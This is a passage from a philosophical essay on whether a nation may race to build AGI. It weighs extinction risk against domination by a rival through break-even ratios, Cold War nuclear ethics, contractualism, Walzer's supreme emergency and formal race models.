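Russell had once taken something like Hook's side. In October 1945 he wrote that he would prefer "all the chaos of war" with atomic bombs to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, finds a utilitarian argument behind Russell's statements of the next few years, that a short war while only one side had the bomb would be less terrible than a later war in which both sides had it. Once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, that argument no longer applied. Russell could change his mind without thinking any better of tyranny, because a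 war to resist it would now do more harm.

### From a slogan to a ratio

McMahan (1986) objects that "red or dead" oversimplifies the choice, because no policy guarantees either outcome, and each only makes one more likely and the other less likely. The philosopher Gregory Kavka had described nuclear deterrence in the same way in 1980, as a choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival superpower.

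A race to AGI has the same structure. Suppose that racing makes extinction more likely and domination by the rival less likely. Racing is then the better bet if

*rise in the chance of extinction × badness of extinction*

is smaller than

*fall in the chance of domination × badness of domination*.

"Badness" here means the loss compared with a future in which neither happens. Rearranging gives the break-even ratio:

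*break-even ratio = fall in the chance of domination ÷ rise in the chance of extinction*

Racing comes out ahead only if extinction is less than this many times as bad as domination.

Suppose, hypothetically, that racing raises the chance of extinction from 5% to 15% and lowers the chance of domination by a rival from 30% to 10%. Racing then reduces the risk of domination by twice as much as it increases the risk of extinction, so anyone who thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as domination should oppose it. If racing raised the chance of extinction by only 2 points, to 7%, that threshold would be ten times as bad, and many more people could support racing.

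In the first case, racing leaves a 75% chance of avoiding both disasters, and restraint leaves only 65%. Since racing is less likely to end in disaster, an opponent of racing has to argue that extinction is much worse than domination.

Lackey reached a similar figure for nuclear deterrence in *Immoral Risks* (1985). He argued that deterrence passes a utilitarian test only if a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence is more than fifteen times less likely than a one-sided attack on a country that has disarmed. He did not believe deterrence met this condition, and concluded that utilitarians should reject it. His figure doesn't carry over to AI, because the lesser disaster in his comparison was a nuclear attack, which is presumably worse than domination alone.

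The ratio depends heavily on what would happen under restraint. The 5% chance of extinction under restraint includes the chance that the rival goes first and loses control. If the rival is careless, that figure should be higher and racing adds less to it. If the rival is so careless that extinction is more likely under restraint than under racing, racing lowers both risks. But an agreement might hold the rival back too. If it cut the chance of domination under restraint from 30% to 15%, racing would reduce that chance by only 5 points. The ratio would then fall to a half, and racing would break even only if extinction were half as bad as domination.

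The ratio also depends on whose domination counts. If racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination by 20 points but raises the chance of American domination by 10, a Brazilian who thinks the two equally bad should count a net fall of only 10 points, which makes the ratio 1. Most people would presumably think American domination milder, so their ratio would be between 1 and 2.

### How much worse is extinction?

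The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors, at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth would remain habitable for perhaps another billion years, so killing the last 1% would also prevent all the lives and achievements that could have followed.

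Some philosophers reject this because they hold that we do not wrong people by failing to bring them into existence. On their view, extinction is bad mainly because it kills those alive now, so they would see a much smaller moral difference between the two wars.

Parfit's argument doesn't automatically settle the comparison with domination, because a tyranny that never ended would also spoil the long future he cared about. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last a million years (roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species) with a steady population, and that life under the rival would be worth half as much as life in freedom. Extinction would then be worse than domination by these multiples:

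| | Rival rules for a century | Rival rules for good |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only people alive today | about 2 | 2 |
| Counting everyone for a million years | 20,000 | 2 |

A century of domination would outlast nearly everyone now alive, so for them it might as well be permanent. Counting future generations makes extinction far worse by comparison. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, and life under domination is half as valuable, a century of it loses the equivalent of 50 years, while extinction loses the full million. If domination were permanent, however, it would affect every future generation, as extinction would, so counting the unborn would hardly change the comparison.

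If extinction is 20,000 times as bad as a century of domination, then cutting the chance of domination by 20 percentage points justifies raising the chance of extinction by no more than ten in a million. Compton's limit of three in a million is quite close to that, which makes it look less eccentric. Accepting a 10% or higher chance of extinction requires some other belief, most likely that the tyranny would never end or that future generations count for little.

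### Could domination be permanent?

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord classify lasting totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if people survived, if they were trapped in a dystopia with no way out. This shared classification does not make the two outcomes equally bad, because a stable tyranny might still contain billions of reasonably happy people.

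Russell's hope depended on tyrannies ending. Hook's reply, which fits AI better than it fitted the bomb, was that people in occupied Europe could resist Hitler partly because some countries remained outside his control. A Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance movement or be destroyed. Hook expected people who had disarmed to avoid war to give in to that threat too.

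The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the great totalitarian states softened largely because less committed leaders replaced Stalin and Mao when they died. Freer and richer countries abroad also gave people something to compare their own lives with. Technology might help a regime screen its future leaders for loyalty, and a world government would leave no other countries for comparison. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

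These are one economist's guesses, made well before anyone had built a capable AI system. The contrast between 0.1% and 25% is more useful than either number, because a decisive strategic advantage would put an end to independent rivals. AI could also supply the surveillance, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Even so, on the million-year sum above, extinction would be 2,000 times worse than a thousand years of life at half value.

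Under the table's assumptions, and counting future people, the case for racing depends on how likely domination is to be permanent. If that chance is 10%, extinction is about 20 times as bad as domination on average, and racing does more expected harm than good in both of the invented examples. If racing adds only 2 percentage points of extinction risk, it breaks even when the chance of permanence is about 20%, but if it adds 10 points, permanence would have to be certain.

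A rival's domination may not be permanent. A regime that relied on superintelligence would have to keep control of it for thousands of years, through changes of ruler and many new generations of machines. The regime could lose control if superintelligence is hard to control, and if it is easy to control, the regime is more likely to last but racing is also less dangerous. An advocate of racing who says the rival would rule forever therefore has some reason to think that racing adds little extinction risk. An advocate who fears both permanent tyranny and frequent loss of control needs to explain why the rival would keep control when others would probably lose it.

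### How bad would life under the rival be?

The calculations so far have assumed that life under the rival would be worth half as much as life in freedom. If it were worth 80% as much, permanent domination would destroy only a fifth of the future's value and extinction would be five times worse, so racing would fail at a ratio of 2. If it were worth nothing, the two outcomes would be equally bad and racing would pass easily. If it were worse than death, extinction would be the lesser evil, as Kristol suspected it might be.

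More than a billion people already live under the Chinese Communist Party. Most of them have jobs, families and pleasures, and it would be strange to claim that their lives are hardly worth living. A ruler with superintelligence might also make his subjects richer and healthier than anyone is now. If value is measured by how people's lives go for them, it is hard to argue that permanent Chinese rule would be nearly as bad as extinction.

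But today's China has to compete with other countries and needs its citizens to work and fight. A ruler who needed nothing from anyone might treat people much worse, so present conditions are a poor guide to life under such a ruler. Many people also value freedom for more than the happiness it brings. Anyone who agrees with Hook that a life of submission forfeits human dignity will consider a comfortable tyranny a great loss even if its subjects don't complain.

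Hook's opponents said that the Soviet Union had grown milder since Stalin's death, and that nothing could justify a war that might destroy mankind. Hook also pointed out that if they believed the second claim, the Soviet Union's mildness was irrelevant, because they would have refused to fight Stalin too. Likewise, in the debate over AI, evidence about Chinese rule is irrelevant to a person who thinks no tyranny could justify *any* added risk of extinction. But hardly anyone holds that view consistently, since it would forbid a country to resist conquest whenever resisting carried the slightest chance of ending the world.

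### The cost of waiting

The comparison so far includes only the dangers of AGI. AGI could also cure diseases and make people much richer, and delaying it would postpone those benefits.

Bostrom presses this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. In this analogy, the condition is mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases of ageing. Bostrom considers only people alive now and supposes they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, they might live another 1,400 years. Building it would then increase their life expectancy even if it had close to a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

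If waiting makes the surgery safer, the patient may do better to wait, so Bostrom isn't recommending a 97% risk. He uses more detailed models to work out how long to wait. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The six months of safety work in the opening example come at about the stage where Bostrom would pause.

The argument depends on leaving out future generations. If future people count equally, the deaths of people now alive are a small part of what is at stake, and even a modest cut in extinction risk is worth a long delay. The argument also assumes that superintelligence would greatly extend life, which nobody knows.

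The economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much extinction risk people should accept for economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society chooses when to stop using it. A year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year, and this multiple rises as people get richer. Society should stop using AI when the multiple reaches ten (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk), because another year of growth is then no longer worth the risk of extinction.

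How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they already are (economists call this logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption grows about 55-fold in that time, and the total chance of extinction reaches about one in three. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1 (also a standard assumption), society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years.

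A small change in an assumption about money lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to 4%. Economists often use coefficients of 2 or higher, so people who think growth alone can justify a large risk are relying on one of the more favourable assumptions. But Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI would make them live longer, even with the higher coefficients. This is because extra years of healthy life don't lose their value in the same way as extra goods, such as a tenth car for someone who already has nine.

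### Having AGI and having it first

Bostrom and Jones weigh the benefits of having advanced AI at all. Most of those benefits don't depend on which country develops it first. A cancer drug designed in Shanghai would work in Chicago, and Americans could probably buy it. If a rival refused to share its cures, that would be part of the harm of domination, which the ratio already includes.

Racing can bring the cures sooner. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose the government in the opening example keeps its six months of safety work, its rival waits too, and the cures therefore arrive six months later. Nearly 0.4% of the people now alive would die before then. On Bostrom's generous assumptions, that loss is about as bad as an extra 0.4 percentage points of extinction risk. If the safety work cuts extinction risk by more than that, people alive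 today gain from waiting.

In the first invented example, racing adds 10 percentage points of extinction risk. Earlier cures alone would make up for that only if racing brought them forward by about 13 years. No one expects a race between two countries a few months apart to speed them up that much. If the rival doesn't wait, the cures arrive on the rival's schedule, so the government's caution causes few deaths by delaying them, though the country may lose its lead.

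So the surgery argument is a good reply to people who would ban superintelligence permanently, but it gives little support to people who would cancel safety work to build it first. Their case has to rest almost entirely on the fear of domination or of a careless rival.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

An obvious objection is that these probabilities are made up. No one has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often one escapes control, and experts' guesses vary enormously. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. A government that puts invented numbers into a formula may only be making its prejudices look scientific.

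Russell's calls for threatening war in the late 1940s show how badly such a calculation can go. His argument assumed that American atomic bombs could defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and he told an audience of students that "some people who knew" had assured him so. Lackey reports that the United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one American bomber completed its mission as planned. A war would probably have killed huge numbers of Russians and left the Red Army in control of Western Europe, the sort of outcome Russell wanted to prevent. He could not have checked what he was told, because the size of the arsenal was secret. Officials who hear from an AI company that the rival is six months behind, or that the company has its own system under control, are in much the same position.

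One reply is that the government still has to decide, even if it refuses to estimate the ratio. Whether it keeps or cancels the six months, it acts as if some ratios were right and others wrong. Writing the ratio down at least shows other people what the government must believe to justify its choice. If the break-even ratio is 2, officials who want to race have to say that extinction is less than twice as bad as domination, and others can then challenge that claim.

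The ratio also depends only on how much racing changes the two risks, not on their overall levels. Two advisers who put the chance of extinction under restraint at 1% and 40% can still agree about whether to race if they agree on how much racing would add to that chance.

A government that is uncertain about those changes should average the possible values of each before taking the ratio. Suppose it thinks racing is equally likely to add 2 or 10 percentage points of extinction risk, and would cut the chance of domination by 20 points either way. The expected rise in extinction risk is 6 points, so the correct ratio is 20/6, or about 3.3. Averaging the ratios for the two cases, 10 and 2, gives 6 instead. That makes racing look nearly twice as attractive as it is, because it gives too much weight to the case in which racing is fairly safe.

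Kavka proposed a way to choose without precise numbers. He suggested that if both outcomes are disasters of roughly the same order, and the graver one is not very likely, it is rational to choose whatever makes a disaster of *either* kind least likely. On this basis he judged nuclear deterrence permissible from a utilitarian point of view. He thought ordinary expected-value reasoning was implausible when nobody could estimate the probabilities, and he also rejected maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome above all else. Maximin is no help with AGI anyway, since extinction is possible whether or not the country races.

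In the first invented example, the total chance of disaster is 25% with racing and 35% with restraint, so Kavka's rule would favour racing. But the rule in effect treats the two disasters as equally bad, so it would approve of racing whenever the break-even ratio was above 1. Treating them as equal is defensible if domination would be permanent and terrible. If domination would last a century and future people count, extinction is thousands of times worse, and the rule does not apply by Kavka's own condition. His method doesn't require exact probabilities, but using it still requires deciding how long a tyranny would last and who matters.

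A contributor to *The Cold War and the West* had "no patience or sympathy" with people who shouted either slogan. The contributor thought the extreme choice might come, but saw no point in making it in advance while other courses remained. This reasoning makes sense for AGI too, because waiting can improve the estimates. The six months of testing in the opening example would make the system safer, and the government would also learn something about how dangerous it is. The government could still stop if the tests went badly. Without them, it might not discover the danger until it had lost control.

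## Moral argument: whether a nation may impose the risk on everyone else

Even if a government works out its break-even ratio and decides that racing is worth the risk, it may have no right to take that risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If it raced and humanity died out, about 24 foreigners would die for every American, and hardly any of those foreigners could have voted against the government that took the risk.

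The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that in utilitarian theory, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. The theory also makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk yourself and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose. Most people think there is a large difference. For example, a man who is free to go over Niagara Falls in a barrel still may not force his neighbour to do it, even for a bigger prize.

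### Compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that individuals have rights which nobody may violate for the greater good. This view is hard to apply to risk, because forbidding any chance of harm would rule out driving a car, while forbidding only actual harm would let someone play Russian roulette on a stranger as long as the gun didn't go off. Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating a right.

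Nozick answered in part that a person may sometimes cross another's boundary without consent, provided he compensates the other enough to leave them no worse off. He made an exception for harms so frightening that people would live in dread of them even if they knew they would be compensated.

Extinction fails this test because it would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. But a country could pay in advance. *Morality and Risk* argues that people may impose a wide range of risks without consent, provided they compensate those at risk for the risk itself.

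American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Even at $1 million, to allow for lower incomes elsewhere, compensating one person for a 10-percentage-point increase in their chance of death would cost $100,000. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $800 trillion, or nearly seven years of the world's economic output. An increase of one point would still cost about $80 trillion. These figures are probably too low, because people usually demand more than ten times as much to accept ten times the risk.

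An advocate of racing could reply that other countries would be compensated with cures, growth and protection from a worse ruler. Those benefits might provide much of the compensation owed if the winner had bound itself to share them. Amodei's proposal, however, offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support the democratic coalition. A country that refused to support it would bear the same risk and receive no share.

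### Justification to each person

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. The principle must be justifiable to each person separately, so small gains to many people cannot add up to outweigh a grave loss to one.

Contractualists disagree about how to treat losses that may never happen. According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the *ex ante* version is based on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and favours whichever action satisfies the strongest individual claim. The *ex post* version is based on the losses people would actually suffer. A vaccine that protects every child from a serious illness but kills one in a million improves every child's prospects, so it is acceptable under the ex ante version. Under the ex post version, the vaccine has to be justified to the child who dies.

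The ex ante version can permit racing. Suppose racing adds 2 percentage points to everyone's chance of dying and cuts a Taiwanese woman's chance of living under Chinese rule by 20 points. If she thinks such a life is worth half as much as a free one, that cut is worth as much to her as a 10-point fall in her chance of dying, so she gains a net 8 points. A farmer in Kenya expects some foreign power to dominate his country whoever wins, so he only loses 2 points. Her claim is stronger than his, so the United States may race. If racing instead adds 10 points to everyone's chance of dying, she breaks even, he loses 10 points, and the United States may not race.

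*On Ex Ante Contractualism* rejects this approach because contractualists would find its implications very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post version instead. That version seems much less favourable to racing, since a person who dies has a greater complaint than one who lives under a tyrant. But it doesn't fit AGI very well. We can be fairly sure that the vaccine will kill some child, whereas with AGI either everyone dies or nobody does, and everyone might die even if the country holds back. The ex post version can't distinguish a 5% chance of extinction from a 15% one without bringing probabilities back in.

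Contractualism also rules out one of the strongest arguments against racing. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a report on how to spend charitable money, explains that any particular future person has only an infinitesimal chance of existing, and so only an infinitesimal claim on us. An opponent of racing who relies on contractualism therefore can't also argue that extinction is thousands of times worse than domination because it would prevent future generations.

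### Fair exchange

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right may be overridden only when the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but each also benefits from being able to drive.

If the United States and China both raced, each would impose a risk on the other, and neither would benefit from this exchange if both would prefer that neither raced. Kenya is in a worse position because it has no programme that could kill every American, so it would bear the risk without imposing one in return.

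A nation could offer other countries fairer terms, such as inspectors in its laboratories, a vote on whether to go ahead after the tests, and a guaranteed share of the benefits. On those terms, a poor country might reasonably accept some danger in return for better medicine. But the terms would take time to negotiate, and a government that develops AGI in secret cannot offer them.

### Racing to protect outsiders

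Restraint, which I have so far treated as harmless, may also put people at risk. If the United States holds back, the Kenyan farmer may face a careless Chinese system instead. A believer in rights can reply that imposing a risk is different from failing to stop someone else from imposing one, so China would be wronging the farmer and the United States would not. But that would be little comfort to the farmer, and it seems better to compare the racing country to someone who shoots at a gunman in a crowd. He may be right to shoot if this makes the bystanders safer, but not if it makes only himself safer.

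A government should be careful not to underestimate the risk it imposes on other countries. In a later preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a calculation could have favoured the 2003 invasion of Iraq only by being optimistic about the harm the war would do, and that "we are not allowed that kind of optimism" when the risks fall on other people. A government that thinks racing would add between 2 and 10 percentage points of extinction risk might fairly use the average if only its own citizens were at risk. If Walzer is right, it should use a figure closer to 10 when it puts everyone else at risk.

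### What a government owes its own citizens

Citizens pay taxes, obey the law and sometimes fight for their country, and they expect protection in return. A government that treated them as just 4% of humanity, with no special claim, would betray that expectation. Walzer writes that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, "but they cannot sacrifice their countrymen". Realists in international relations go further. *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) quotes one of them, Steven Forde, who thinks that serving the common good when other states refuse to may be immoral, given what a state owes its members.

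How much a government must favour its own citizens to justify racing depends on how much risk racing adds. Suppose again that it adds 2 points of extinction risk, that every American gains as much from it as the woman in Taiwan, and that every foreigner is in the farmer's position. Each American is then better off by the equivalent of 8 points, but there are 24 foreigners for every American, and they lose 2 points each, or 48 in all. On this count, racing is justified only if the government gives an American more than six times the weight of a foreigner. Judging by their spending on foreign aid, most governments favour their own citizens much more than that. If racing adds 10 points, no weight is high enough, because Americans gain nothing overall.

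The comparison with foreign aid is misleading and may make six to one look modest, because people generally accept a good deal of favouritism in deciding whom to help but very little in deciding whom to endanger. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's operation and leave strangers' children without one, but he may not drive her to hospital so fast that every child he passes has a 2% chance of being killed.

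The philosopher Robert Goodin noticed in 1988 that states often treat their own citizens worse than foreigners. A government may conscript its citizens or take their land for a road, but it may not do these things to people in the next country. This makes sense if citizens also get a vote and a share of the benefits. By the same reasoning, a government has more right to impose risks on its own people than on outsiders.

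Walzer's theory of war supports this reply, despite his remark about countrymen. He accepts that soldiers attacking a military target may sometimes kill civilians without intending to, but says they must also try to save civilians, even at some risk to their own lives. In an AI race, a country would similarly have to accept some risk to its own position to spare outsiders a larger one. This duty would not oblige the country to submit to a tyrant, but it would probably oblige it to keep the six months of safety work if its lead were five months and a rival's victory would be damaging but not final.

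### Supreme emergency

Late in 1940 Britain began bombing the centres of German cities. Walzer estimates that the raids eventually killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. He thinks it is normally wrong to aim at civilians, but he allows an exception for what Churchill called a "supreme emergency". The danger must be extraordinary, horrifying and imminent, and there must be no other way to fight and win. In Walzer's view Britain was in such an emergency from the summer of 1940, when France fell, to the summer of 1942. By then the Soviet Union and the United States had given it other ways to win. Most of the Germans killed in the raids died after that, and Walzer thinks their deaths had no justification.

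*The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if supreme emergencies exist, any situation that justifies going to war ought to be one, because war foreseeably kills innocent people even when nobody aims at them. A government that knowingly puts every human life at risk by racing would seem to need an excuse at least as good, even if, as an advocate of racing might say, it doesn't mean to kill anyone.

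An AI race could meet the condition about the nature of the danger. Permanent rule by a regime like the Nazis would certainly qualify, and Walzer is inclined, "not without hesitation and worry", to accept a threat to a single nation as sufficient. But he has enslavement and massacre in mind, so losing markets or influence to China would not be enough.

Imminence is harder to establish. A rival's AGI may be only months away, but to dominate the world with it, the rival would also have to gain a decisive advantage, keep control of the system and choose to use it for conquest. Bellamy explains that Walzer requires the danger to be present and real, and that fear of a future danger isn't enough. Advocates of racing can fairly answer that a country cannot build a lead in a week, so by the time the danger is present it will be too late. But governments have used much the same argument to defend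 preventive war, which Walzer rejects. In his preface he writes that states should respond to the evil a regime is doing, and not go to war over the evil it is capable of doing.

Countries also still have other options. Walzer favours containing regimes that are dangerous but not yet attacking anyone, as with the embargo and inspections imposed on Iraq after 1991. Chip controls are a fairly close parallel to the embargo. A country can also guard its laboratories, threaten sabotage or seek an agreement, and until it has seriously tried these it can't call racing its last resort. Neither Bellamy's nor Lund's view of Walzer's exception gives advocates of racing much support. Bellamy rejects the exception entirely, partly because he thinks leaders *always* have a better alternative than attacking civilians. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends it, partly because its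 limits are so tight.

In *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, Walzer's conditions are that the state must be the victim of aggression and about to lose a war. Neither is true of the United States or China, so racing does not meet the conditions.

The supreme emergency exception also limits whom a state may harm. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, notes that writers usually use it to justify harming members of the group that poses the threat, not bystanders. Walzer suspects the British would have found it harder to bomb French cities than German ones, although he thinks French and German civilians had the same right not to be murdered. Nearly everyone killed by a failed AI race would be a bystander.

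Sandin reports that Walzer also sets an upper limit. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", Walzer lets a community in a supreme emergency do whatever is necessary, as long as it does not bring about an even worse disaster. His only example of such a disaster is "the destruction of humanity itself". Racing would only risk that disaster. Sandin asks how anyone acting in an emergency could know that they were staying within the limit, since people are worse at judging consequences when they are rushed and frightened.

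Walzer defends the bombing as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". The British knew roughly what they were doing to German cities but could not measure the harm a Nazi victory would do. In an AI race, the harm a nation risks by racing and the harm it hopes to prevent are both immeasurable.

Nuclear deterrence may be the best precedent for racing. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, recalls that Walzer reluctantly accepted it, although it rested on a threat to destroy millions of civilians. So Walzer was willing to let governments keep the whole world in danger for decades. But those governments made the threat to avoid having to carry it out, and if deterrence worked, nobody launched anything, whereas a country that succeeds in racing builds the dangerous system.

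### "If we do not build it, they will"

Officials and company heads often say that AGI is coming anyway, so their restraint would achieve nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

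Glover takes the excuse seriously because he judges acts by their consequences, and so has no reason to call an act wrong if it changes nothing. He notes that the excuse would cover almost anything, even contract killing, since someone will always be willing to do it. But he thinks it is usually false, because people who use it overlook side effects. A scientist who refuses to do weapons research can do something more useful, may slightly lower its standing among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A country that races to build AGI would look like a hypocrite if it called for restraint, and would probably persuade nobody.

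The excuse is weaker for AGI than for Glover's scientist. When a laboratory has one vacancy, whoever takes the job keeps someone else out. But a nation that builds AGI first doesn't prevent a rival from building it later. Unless the winner uses force or threats to stop the rival, the world gets two systems built in a hurry.

Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, in which one person's act changes what others do, which changes what still others do. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A race works the same way if each country speeds up because the other has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this danger in racing, but they think no AGI race had begun when they wrote, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between countries.

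Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether American racing makes China more likely to race. Suppose the chance of losing control of AGI is 5% if neither country races, 15% if one does and 20% if both do. An American official thinks there is a 90% chance that China will race whatever the United States does. On that estimate, American racing raises the risk from 14% to 19.5%. Now suppose that American restraint would lower the chance of China racing to 50%. The risk under restraint is then 10%, so racing adds 9.5 percentage points instead of 5.5. In that case, the claim that "they will build it anyway" is true partly because the United States raced.

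The companies can make a similar excuse, since with half a dozen laboratories competing, each can say that its own withdrawal would barely slow the race. Glover answers with a story about a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunches, one lunch each. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of any single bean, but together the bandits still take every lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of every villager's loss, which adds up to one whole lunch.

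Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses how such cases trouble people who judge acts by their consequences, because enough acts together do harm even though no single act seems to make a difference. He answers that an act which probably changes nothing may still have a small chance of causing the harm, and that this chance counts against it. For a leading AI company, the chance is not even very small. Tiefensee (2019), in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, rejects the excuse that one's own act makes no difference.

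Glover's other opponents think he concedes too much by making everything depend on results. Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams thought it was not obvious that he should accept, because it matters what *he* does as well as what happens. Glover thinks this view is too concerned with protecting one's own virtue, and that the traveller should shoot because nineteen more people would otherwise die.

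I think Glover's argument is stronger than Williams's when applied to governments, because other people would suffer if an official refused to act just to keep a clear conscience. But their disagreement matters less here than it seems to, because the traveller saves nineteen lives by shooting. If racing makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone, Glover has as much reason to oppose it as Williams does.

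If a rival will race no matter what, an advocate can drop the claim that racing makes no difference and argue instead that it helps, because the world is safer if the more careful country gets there first. This is a respectable argument, but it holds only if the country stays more careful than its rival. A government that cancels six months of safety work to keep a careless rival from winning may become just as careless.

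### The symmetry test

Suppose a country may risk human extinction to avoid domination by a rival. If that is a moral principle, it applies to every country. Chinese leaders have reason to fear American domination, so China may race too, and so may Russia or India if they are able. Americans who accept the principle would have no grounds to complain when China takes the same risk. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* similarly raises the possibility that a neutral version of Walzer's exception would be open to our enemies too.

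The symmetry test applies to the justification a country offers. If the United States would not accept that justification from China, it has to name a relevant difference between the two countries. The test does not show that a country should disarm alone. Glover warns that a state which asks only "what if everyone did this?", and ignores how others will behave, might give up its weapons and be destroyed.

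The obvious candidate for a morally relevant difference between the rivals is their form of government. Few people would say that Britain's right to fight Nazi Germany gave Germany an equal right to fight Britain. Walzer writes that genuine democracies have not engaged in mass murder of their own citizens, and that democracy, even when a foreign army imposes it, leaves more choices open than other systems do. His example is the clause on women's equality that the American occupation put into Japan's constitution, which the Japanese can repeal if enough of them want to. He also recalls that British voters replaced Churchill in the middle of the Potsdam conference in 1945. If someone is going to hold overwhelming power, it is better for that to be a government its people can remove. On this argument, the principle that a country may race to prevent tyranny applies to every country, though in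 this case it favours the United States.

One argument against imposing the risk is that American voters can accept a danger for themselves but not for Kenyans. Extinction is equally bad whoever causes it, and an elected government is not automatically better at controlling machines. Walzer adds that the record of democracies abroad "is less satisfactory", and everyone outside the United States would be subject to its conduct. Each government would also be the judge in its own case. Chinese officials can say sincerely that they are protecting about a sixth of humanity from foreign domination, and there is no court that both sides would accept.

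I think the difference between the regimes is a good reason to hope that the United States wins if somebody must. It may also be a reason for the farmer in Kenya to accept somewhat more risk for an American victory than for a Chinese one, depending on how differently he expects the two countries to treat him. But it does not settle how much risk either country may impose on him without asking.

A narrower, more defensible principle would let a country race if its rival will race regardless, it has no gentler way to stop the rival, and its racing leaves outsiders safer than they would otherwise be. An American could accept China using the same principle. But the two countries cannot both make the world safer by beating the other, so if both rely on the principle, at least one is mistaken. A country that was in fact safer could prove it by letting outsiders inspect its work, though the inspections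 would slow it somewhat.

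## What formal models of races show

Whether a rival would race regardless depends partly on what it expects to gain or lose. Game theorists study such questions by giving each side a few options, assigning a number (a payoff) to every outcome, and looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. An equilibrium can be terrible for both sides, because escaping it may require them to change together.

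### Trading safety for speed

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster for every team, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

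Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 minus its *enmity*, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). A government that thinks extinction is twice as bad as domination by a rival has an enmity of 0.5.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1, which means a team gets nothing from losing. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by going just below 0.5, and it will accept the resulting 50% chance of disaster. The leader expects this and cuts its own safety level, the follower cuts again, and so on until the leader reaches 0.3. The follower could then win only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it gives up. The leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

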